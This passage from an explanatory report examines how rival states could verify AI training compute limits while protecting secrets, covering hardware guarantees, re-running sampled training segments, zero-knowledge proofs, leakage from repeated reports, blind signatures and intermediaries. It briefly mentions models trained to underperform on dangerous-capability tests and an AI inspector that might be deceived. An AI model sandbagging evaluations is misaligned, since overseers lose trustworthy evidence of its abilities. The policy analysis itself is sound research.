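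Nobody knows what the devices would cost. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate paying an extra 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. On the $3.1 billion of chips in the running example, that would be $31 million to $620 million.

The time needed to deploy the hardware may be a bigger problem than its price. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from the day a manufacturer started work. If that work started in early 2027, the new chips would displace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could separate them from the chips more easily. One option is to replace the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster.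 The new card could observe the data passing through it without relying on the AI chip's own reports.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

### Re-running parts of the training

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that relies less on special hardware. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including code, data and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask for the matching parts of the record, and repeat those parts of the training to see whether they got the same weights.

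Later researchers have focused on where to repeat the work, since whoever does it needs the developer's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways two states could verify each other's hardware and code, as well as enclosures of different sizes for the equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, proposes a system for rival states, one that engineers could quickly add to existing data centers.

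In the running example, the procedure might go as follows.

1. Taps on the network cables capture the data that passes between machines during the run.
2. The developer stores these records, commits to them with a hash tree and gives the authorizing state only the final fingerprint.
3. The two states draw random numbers together to choose some segments of the run. The developer can't predict the choice when it makes its commitments.
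4. The developer takes the records of those segments to a small data center that has no connection to the outside world and that both states have inspected.
5. Computers there repeat the segments, count the operations and report only whether the results match the record and the count is within the limit.

Repeating a small fraction of the run can be enough to catch cheating. Suppose the developer divides the 100 days into 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes each. If it has falsified 5% of them, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of including at least one of the false ones. Repeating 50 segments takes 0.5% of the original computation, or the equivalent of 500 chips for 100 days. If only 1% of the segments are false, a sample of 50 has just a 39% chance of catching one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 segments, or the equivalent of 3,000 chips for 100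 days, which is more than a small data center.

Storage would be affordable. A copy of the 1.7-trillion-parameter model, including the extra values needed to resume training, takes about 20 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter. Ten thousand copies would take up 200 petabytes and cost about $4 million to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte. The developer could also store fewer copies and recreate the missing ones when inspectors asked for them.

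The rival would see the fingerprints, the choice of segments and the result. It wouldn't see the weights or data, but they would sit unencrypted in a building that its own experts had helped to equip. The MIRI working paper relies on isolation and physical monitoring to prevent leaks. It also proposes repeating the work on several kinds of trusted computers, perhaps one American and another Chinese, so that a rigged machine would give a different result from the others. This wouldn't protect the weights, because a single machine with a hidden transmitter could leak them. The UN's experience in Iraq suggests that both states would search the building thoroughly.

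Repeating an honest training run doesn't always produce exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can slightly change the total, and thousands of chips may add in a different order the second time. These small differences can grow over many steps. Inspectors would have to either accept results that are close but not identical, which could let some cheating go undetected, or require the developer to use software that always adds in the same order, which can slow training.

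The taps also need protection, because a developer that controls them can leave traffic out of the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could later check the data against the fingerprints in a secure facility. This would give them raw evidence of how the cluster used its chips, but they would still have to establish whether that use complied with the agreement.

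This design could probably be ready sooner than the guarantee processor, because the network equipment and the computers for the re-run can be fairly ordinary. But it is still at the working-paper stage, and MIRI published its version partly to find out where other researchers disagree. An early system would probably verify inference first, because inference is easier to check than training.

### Proving the training itself

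In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could cover the whole training run. The developer would prove that the run started from random weights, took a stated number of steps on committed data and ended with the committed model. The authorizing state would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, so the proof wouldn't require trusted chips, a sealed enclosure or a shared building.

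A verifier can check a large calculation without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers v and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Proof systems for neural networks use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, and keep the matrices inside cryptographic commitments. Operations such as exponentials don't fit this method well, so the developer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

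The developer must do far more work than the verifier, because every elementary step of the original calculation requires computationally intensive cryptographic operations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical overhead of 1,000 times or more. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving full training for large language models as impractical with current methods. The table compares results from these two papers with two others, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

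| System | What the developer proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One step of training a small add-on | A language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkGPT | Inference | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds |
| zkLLM | Inference | Up to 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's test result | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

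The largest model whose training anyone has proved depends on what counts as training. For full training, in which every weight can change, the best example in the table is VGG-11. The version that Kaizen's developers used had about 10 million parameters, so the hypothetical model would be about 170,000 times larger.

The largest model on which anyone has proved fine-tuning steps appears to have 13 billion parameters. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices beside them. In that LLaMA model, a typical weight matrix has about 26 million entries, and a small matrix added to it has about 82,000, or 0.3% as many. Liao and colleagues also used only one training example per step, while frontier developers use thousands.

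None of these methods is close to practical for a frontier run. At an overhead of 1,000 times, the 100,000 chips in the example would take about 274 years to prove their 100 days of training. Renting enough chips to finish the proof in another 100 days would cost about $480 billion at the price assumed earlier. Even if each of the run's 8.6 million one-second steps were as small as a VGG-11 step, proving them one after another at Kaizen's speed would take nearly 250 years.

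Checking a proof takes far less time than producing one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combined proofs of 10,000 steps into a single 2.6-megabyte proof, which a laptop checked in 132 milliseconds. At about 17 seconds per step, the developer would have needed 47 hours to produce the original proofs.

Random sampling could reduce the developer's work here too. If the developer committed to every step and then proved one in 100,000, chosen at random afterwards, it would prove about 86 steps and add roughly 1% to the cost of the run. A developer that had falsified 5% of its steps would have about a 1% chance of escaping detection. But each proof would cover a training step of a model with more than a trillion parameters, and the published systems haven't been shown to work at close to that size. The MIRI working paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, for use "if and when they mature".

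Anchuri and colleagues developed a much faster way to check inference by sampling. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, and the verifier asks to see a few along a random path through the network. This takes milliseconds rather than minutes. But the verifier sees those values directly, so the method isn't zero-knowledge and would reveal something about the model. The team thinks the method could be made zero-knowledge and still be faster than existing proofs. They also note that slower proofs are more acceptable for training than for inference, because developers train models much less often than they run them.

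Even a fast proof of training may reveal the model's architecture (how it arranges its layers and calculations). In Liang and colleagues' system, the weights are secret but the architecture is public. A frontier developer may consider its architecture one of its most valuable secrets. A proof system could hide more of it, but this would usually require more computation.

The proof also covers only the calculation the developer chose to present. It can show that 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP are enough to turn the committed data into the committed model, but not that the chips did nothing else or that the training data didn't come from a larger, unlicensed model. To verify either point, the authorizing state would still need a meter, a registry or an inspection.

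### Which claims a developer could prove

Privacy-preserving methods work best when a rule is about something a computer can count or compare. For most fields on the request form, the two states could find a narrower claim that reveals less.

| Field | Claim that could replace it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | The run stayed below the ceiling | Covers only chips in the scheme |
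| Type and number of chips | Every chip used is on the registry | Says nothing about unregistered chips |
| Site | The chips are in an agreed region | Location checks are only approximate |
| Start date and length | The run took place within the license period | The license period is itself informative |
| Developer | The applicant is on an approved list | A short list hides little |
| Purpose | None | The same model can serve many purposes |
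| Type of data | An agreed filter found no gene or protein sequences | The filter can miss disguised data |
| Safety tests | The model stayed below a danger threshold on an agreed test | The model may have learned to underperform |

The claim about total computation is the most useful for a compute ceiling, but even a perfect proof of it would leave out chips that the authorizing state doesn't know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders could mostly detect data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, outsiders couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A secret site at the top of that range could repeat the hypothetical run in 100 days. An authorizing state that relied on proofs would therefore still need a chip registry and its own intelligence.

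Proving claims about a model's test results is closer to practical use than proving claims about its training. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions. Another approach is to run the test in secure hardware. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of this kind in August with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners, who tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. Google DeepMind called it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. But the partners were cooperating, whereas an authorizing state would have to assume that its rival might attack the equipment.

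A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is also weak evidence if the developer wanted a low score. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem. In principle, a guarantee processor could check that no such training took place, but they think this would be hard without exposing details of the training.

Some claims depend on facts outside the computer. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may depend on laboratory work, which a proof about arithmetic can't cover. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes related theoretical limits on how short a proof can be when the calculation consults an outside source of answers, even if nothing needs to be kept secret. The two states could agree to trust the outside source, such as a laboratory that signs its results, but each would then also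 have to worry about whether that source is honest.

Intended use is the clearest case of a claim that nobody can prove this way. The same weights can both answer customers' questions and look for flaws in a rival's software, and no step of the training calculation records which use the developer intended. A government can also decide on a different use after the run ends.

The two states could restrict how a model is used instead of asking what the rival intends to do with it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could keep a model encrypted except on approved chips in known civilian data centers. The authorizing state wouldn't have to believe that its rival had no military plans for the model, because the model wouldn't run on chips in a weapon. But a military could still use it remotely through an ordinary account at one of the civilian sites.

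Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower programs for claims that can't be checked using chips. These methods can cover almost any kind of claim, but they protect secrets poorly, since an engineer who explains what a model is for may also explain how it works. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of an AI inspector that both states trust. It could examine a model in private and report only its conclusion, which might allow zero-knowledge checks of properties too complex to write as a formula. If it could also read the developer's internal plans, it might give a useful answer about the model's purpose. But each state would need to be confident that the other hadn't influenced the inspector's judgment or found a way to deceive it.

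## What still leaks when the contents are hidden, and what can reduce it?

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the claim, but the rival can still learn from the claim and how it arrives. Suppose the developer in the running example proves every week that its run is using only registered chips and is still below 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Without breaking any cryptography, the rival can see when each proof arrives, who the applicant is, which chips signed it, and which limit it refers to.

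| What stays visible | Why hiding the contents doesn't hide it | What the rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a request | The chips stay locked without a license | A large run is coming |
| Its date | The license has to arrive before the run starts | When a new model might be ready |
| The number of requests | Each run or renewal needs its own license | The pace of development |
| The applicant | Someone has to answer for the run | Which company is training |
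| The chips | Each chip signs with its own key | The site and the size of the cluster |
| The limit | A proof has to refer to a stated number | The rough scale, if there are several limits |

If a treaty set limits at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a developer that applied under the higher one would reveal the size of its run to within a factor of ten. If the treaty had only one limit, applying under it would reveal almost nothing about the run's size.

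### How yes-or-no reports add up

One yes-or-no report a week for 100 days makes 14 reports. These have 2^14 = 16,384 possible patterns, so they can carry up to 14 bits. In the earlier example, a single total accurate to 1% carried only 7.9 bits.

The reports carry the full 14 bits only if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, and an honest developer's answers are more predictable. If each has a 95% chance of being yes, still independently, the 14 reports carry about 4 bits. If the question is whether a run is under way, and the run is unbroken, there are 106 possible patterns of answers, or 6.7 bits. But the rival learns from those bits the weeks in which the run started and ended, which may be what it most wanted to know.

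A rival that can choose the limit learns even more. Suppose it knows the total is between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. It asks whether the total is below 3.16 × 10^26, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and the answer is no. It then asks about 5.62, 4.22 and 3.65 × 10^26, and each answer is yes. After these four answers, it knows the total is between 3.16 and 3.65 × 10^26, and after eight it knows the total to within 1%. The two states should therefore fix the limit in the treaty and refuse to prove anything about other numbers.

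*Bits Leaked per Query*, a study of how attackers extract hidden information from language models, shows that the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to what each query leaks, and grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy the attacker wants. By this rule, a state that halves the leak from each report makes its rival wait for twice as many reports. But doubling the number of reports is also enough for a rival to cut its chance of error from 10% to 1%. The experiments were on language models rather than treaty reports, so they support the general rule but not a specific estimate in weeks.

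Even a missing report can carry information. MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system in which computers belonging to different states examine the developer's records, and a verdict leaves the building only if they agree. The rival's computer could block the verdict by deliberately giving a wrong answer, and the rival would learn one bit from the missing verdict. The paper therefore proposes an agreed limit on such faults.

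That limit has to be very low, because the date of a fault also carries information. If the computer reports daily and may fail on up to three days in 100, it can produce any of 166,751 patterns. That is more than 17 bits, enough to identify one model design from a list of 160,000. Three monthly verdicts could carry at most three bits. The working paper warns that even a few bits could matter, because the rival's computer would be working directly on the weights and training data.

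### When secure hardware is in a state's hands

Attestation hides a run's contents only while the hardware is secure. Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have repeatedly broken it, and have sometimes recovered the keys it uses to sign attestations. A government laboratory would have far more time and money for such attacks.

The requesting state could sign false reports if it recovered a key, and the authorizing state might use a weakness to read what the hardware was supposed to hide.

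Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that commercial chip designs may not be secure enough because their makers usually plan for weaker attackers and hurry to release new chips, and buyers can't easily judge a chip's security. Baker and colleagues expect both built-in security features and external monitoring devices to remain vulnerable to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

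Secure hardware can also leak when nobody has broken it. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) studied their own platform, which analyzes data from many users while limiting what the operator can see. They concluded that certain side channels are inevitable in any system that, like theirs, combines several existing confidential virtual machines (protected environments for running programs). They showed that adding random noise reduces the leak from two of the channels.

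Noise is less effective when reports repeat. If each daily total had an independent random error of about 20%, the average of 100 daily totals would be accurate to about 2%. A state that relied on noise would have to add more as the number of reports grew, which would make the reports less useful for oversight.

### Reporting less often, later or in less detail

The simplest way to avoid revealing individual requests is to approve a compute quota in advance. The developer with five runs in 15 months used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If the authorizing state had approved 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for the whole period, it would have seen one number instead of five dated requests, but it could not have objected to any particular run. The developer could have used the whole quota on a single run 1.7 times as large as its biggest, so the agreement would still need a ceiling for each run. Both states would also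 have a reason to ask for more than they needed, which would weaken the limit.

Reports on a fixed schedule hide when a run takes place. Every registered site could send the same kind of report each Monday, whether its chips were training a model or idle. However, a fixed schedule also delays the detection of violations. If a developer broke the rules on a Tuesday, the rival wouldn't find out for six days, during which the example cluster would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

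A fixed schedule suits reports better than requests, because a developer wants its license when its cluster is ready. The developer could file a request every month and let most of the licenses lapse, but the authorizing state would then waste time reviewing runs nobody intended to start.

With batching, each state would submit all its developers' requests for a quarter together. This works well only if the batch is large. BIS's estimate that at most 15 companies exceeded its proposed thresholds suggests that a quarterly batch might contain only a few big runs, and the rival could often guess whose they were. Batching is more useful against leaks through the exact timing of messages. The MIRI working paper proposes that the monitored state receive outgoing messages and resend them in batches or at random times. The network taps it describes also send no timestamps, because the last digits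 of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.

A longer reporting delay protects secrets better but can make monitoring useless as a warning. If each quarterly report arrives 90 days after the quarter ends, the rival would learn of a forbidden 100-day run that began on the first day of a quarter around day 180, 80 days after the run finished. Daley points out that a monitor that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The states could delay routine reports but send alarms immediately. The rival would then learn from the absence of an alarm only that the equipment had found no violation, which the rival probably expected anyway.

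Limits on retention guard against the possibility that the rival could learn more from old records as its methods improve. A rule requiring the authorizing state to delete its records after two years would be hard to enforce, since nobody can prove that a government has kept no copy. The MIRI design avoids this problem by giving the rival only fingerprints. The records never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form, so a future break in the encryption wouldn't expose them. Deleting the records would still weaken oversight, because inspectors couldn't re-examine an old run with better software.

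Coarse totals can leave room for cheating. Suppose the authorizing state checks a developer's declared computation against a quarterly meter total rounded to the nearest 10^26 FLOP. Rounding could then explain a gap of up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could hide 2 × 10^26 FLOP over four quarters, more than half of the hypothetical run. Kimpson and colleagues studied a similar problem with electricity and derived an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden given a power record. They also examined how additional information could help, but the requesting state would have to disclose it.

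The MIRI working paper argues that totals alone, however accurate, can't show whether a state is following rules about which models it may run or what it may use them for. The objection is fair for a broad agreement but weaker for one that only caps computation.

### Private electricity bills

The states can avoid the rounding problem for a computation cap by checking exact figures before anyone rounds them. Cryptographers have designed a way to do this for electricity bills. Half-hourly readings from a smart meter can reveal when a household wakes up, cooks or goes on holiday. If prices change during the day, the electricity company can't calculate the bill from one monthly total, but it doesn't need to see the readings either.

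In 2011, Alfredo Rial and George Danezis proposed a scheme in which meter readings stay with the household. The meter signs a commitment to each reading. The household calculates its own bill and sends it to the company with the signed commitments and evidence that the bill matches them.

For simple prices, Pedersen's commitments (g^x × h^r, mod p) are enough, because raising a commitment to the power of a price gives a commitment to the reading times that price. As in the earlier toy example, let p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. A household uses 1 unit at a price of 2 and then 2 units at a price of 3, so it owes 8. With random numbers 5 and 3, the meter's two commitments are 3 and 16. The company squares the first and cubes the second, which leaves remainders of 9 and 2, and multiplies these to get 18. The household then reveals the bill, 8, and the combined random number, 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 19. The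 commitment made from these two numbers is 18 as well, so the bill is correct. With thousands of readings and numbers of realistic size, the company couldn't work out any single reading from the bill.

In a training run, each chip would take the place of the meter and commit to its operation count every hour. Weights for different number formats could take the place of prices, since an 8-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one. The authorizing state would get an exact check without seeing even a rounded total.

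Idle chips would also have to send commitments, or the rival could see when the chips were working. A commitment to zero looks the same as a commitment to any other number. Hourly commitments from 100,000 chips over 100 days would total 240 million. At 32 bytes each, they would take up less than 8 gigabytes, so this protection would require little storage.

The chips would need much stronger protection than a household's electricity meter, because tampering with them might win a state a strategic contest rather than save a little money. A state may also want to hide which site is training, whereas the electricity company knows which household each bill belongs to.

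### Licenses that the rival signs unseen

The authorizing state could sign licenses without seeing them, so that they don't reveal the site to it. This is called a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in 1982 for electronic money that a bank couldn't trace. It works like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside.

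In the widely used RSA system, the signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The signature on a message m is the remainder when m^d is divided by n. To hide the message, the developer multiplies it by r^e, where r is random. The signer raises the result to the power d, which gives m^d × r, and the developer divides by r to get the signature.

In a toy version, let n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. The developer's message is 9 and its random number is 2, so it calculates 9 × 2³ = 72 and sends the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 17. The signer calculates 17^27 and sends back its remainder after dividing by 55, which is 8. The developer divides 8 by 2 to get the signature, 4. Anyone can check the signature, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 9, the original message. The signer saw only 17 and 8, so it can't later tell which request produced the signature.

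Blind signatures could turn a quota into tokens. At the start of the period, the rival would blindly sign 120 tokens, each allowing 10^25 FLOP, using a key reserved for tokens of that value. The hypothetical run would need 35 of them. The chips would check each signature, and the rival wouldn't know which site had used which token.

A developer could copy a token and use it twice, so someone must keep a list of used ones. If the rival kept the list and saw 35 tokens arrive in one day, it would know that a large run had begun. The chips could report used tokens once a quarter, but then a copied token might go unnoticed for three months.

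Unlinkable licenses also make enforcement harder. If the rival later discovered a danger at one site, it couldn't tell which tokens to cancel. A company could also pass its tokens to a military laboratory without the rival knowing. The protection depends on the number of plausible sites. If five could host the run, the rival would have a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, and satellite images might improve the odds.

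Even when the contents are hidden, the chips' own signatures could identify the site. Some security standards include anonymous attestation, in which a chip proves that it belongs to a certified group without revealing which member it is. But this would make it harder for the authorizing state to notice if one compromised chip were signing for thousands of others.

### Letting someone else see the details

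A secretariat, a group of other countries or an automatic rule could stand between the requesting state and its rival.

In Daley's imagined agreement, a secretariat that both states govern receives narrowly specified records of chip use. It compares them with chip inventories and asks for access to a site if something looks wrong. Each government needs to be told only whether the other is complying. But a joint secretariat would probably employ people from both countries, and either government could press its own nationals for details. Governments that lent staff and equipment to the UN inspections in Iraq gained considerable influence by doing so.

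The rival would learn from a request for access alone that something had looked wrong at a particular site. The secretariat could disguise such visits by also inspecting sites at random, though each extra visit would expose an innocent developer to inspectors.

Uppsala University (2026) has proposed an AI Treaty Organization that would combine continuous monitoring, on-site inspection of anomalies and information sharing among many countries to build trust. But sharing information widely would also give the rival more of what an intermediary is supposed to keep from it. The proposal leaves staffing, automatic triggers and access rules for later work. A tool from Uppsala University (2026) for scoring the strength of arms-control verification gives depth of access one of its two highest weights, so an AI agreement that kept inspectors away from sensitive details would lose points even if its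 cryptography worked well.

Third countries could instead hold the keys that unlock the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so a developer's chips would stop working only if all of those states refused. A developer could then apply to the government it feared least, and the rival might never see the request. But a lenient keyholder could approve everything. If all five members of a group had to approve, one lenient member couldn't authorize a run alone, but all five would see the request. If each had an independent 5% chance of letting a spy read it, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

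Countries outside the rivalry could also provide equipment. The MIRI working paper calls for at least three computers to examine the records, one trusted by each rival and one by a third party. *Verification for International AI Governance* discusses placing a shared data center on neutral ground. A neutral site would be easier to guard than a checking room in every data center, but the developer would have to send sensitive records out of its building.

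Automatic rules disclose the least, because the developer doesn't have to ask anyone for permission. In one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, the chips would block the training of any model above a certain size unless it had passed agreed safety checks. The participating states would approve changes to the rules but not individual runs, so the rival wouldn't learn who was training a model, when, or even that a run had taken place.

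It would also have no routine evidence that the locks still worked. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state might secretly find a way around the restrictions and then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. They think agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable than automatic rules. A state that noticed its rival abandoning such an agreement could respond at once, without first unlocking its own chips. Automatic rules would also miss many dangers that depend on how someone later uses the model.

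### Why a discretionary veto resists these remedies

All of these remedies withhold something that a state with a discretionary veto would want to know. With a quota, there is no individual run to judge. With blind signatures, the authorizing state can't see what it is approving. If a third country decides, the rival no longer has the veto. Even a zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that both sides agreed on in advance, and a discretionary veto doesn't provide one.

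*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* describes a similar difficulty with an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for duty, because checking the assessment requires a physician's judgment as well as a calculation. An employer might accept the judgment of a physician it trusts, and a government could likewise let a secretariat read the request and recommend an answer. But if the secretariat recommended approving a run that the government feared might give its rival a decisive lead, officials would want to know why, and would find it hard to defend the approval to their own leaders if only the secretariat had seen the reasons. The requesting state would also find it hard to accept a refusal without reasons.

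A veto needs less information if its main purpose is bargaining. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use a mutual veto regularly, but see it as a way for a state that is falling behind to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. The simplest version would let each side disable much of the other's AI computing. A government could threaten that without reading any license requests, but carrying out the threat would also shut down ordinary commercial services. A more precise veto would cover only new kinds of training run that advance the frontier of AI. Aarne and Petrie say this version would be harder to implement. It would also disclose more, because the authorizing state would have to know what was new about each run.

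### Filterability

Daley wants the whole monitoring system, not just its cryptography, to meet his standard of filterability. Under this standard, both institutions and technology must keep the compliance claim separate from all other information, and the monitored state must be able to verify what the monitor collected, what it kept and whom it told. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they happen to see isn't enough.

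*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) gives an example of technical separation: a detector that counts neutrons only within chosen time windows and never records the full spectrum, which could reveal a weapon's design. An information barrier, by contrast, collects the sensitive data and then guards it. An electricity meter for AI training could similarly have a physical filter that blocks fast readings, and both states could inspect the filter before installing it.

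Software might give the monitored state a record of every disclosure. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a system that stops an AI service from releasing anything derived from a user's private data until it has declared the disclosure. The user can then inspect the declaration. An AI treaty could require the same of the authorizing state's equipment. But the system is built for confidential computing and protects users from a company, so against a state it would have the same hardware weaknesses.

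The technical body would have to specify which attackers it is designing against, and what each monitoring method could reveal to them, before it runs the leakage tests that Daley wants. Some practical testing has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification hardware, describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing. A government-funded team attacks verification equipment there and publishes what it finds, including failures.

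No published test has shown that a monitoring system can protect secrets from a determined state. Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could do this. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic forecast that five years of serious effort could make rules on data center computation verifiable while protecting secrets, but this depends on equipment that nobody has finished building.

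Filterability also covers only the channels that the agreement creates. Daley notes that it can't restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Even if Monday's report contained only a yes, the rival could compare it with a satellite photograph from the same day.
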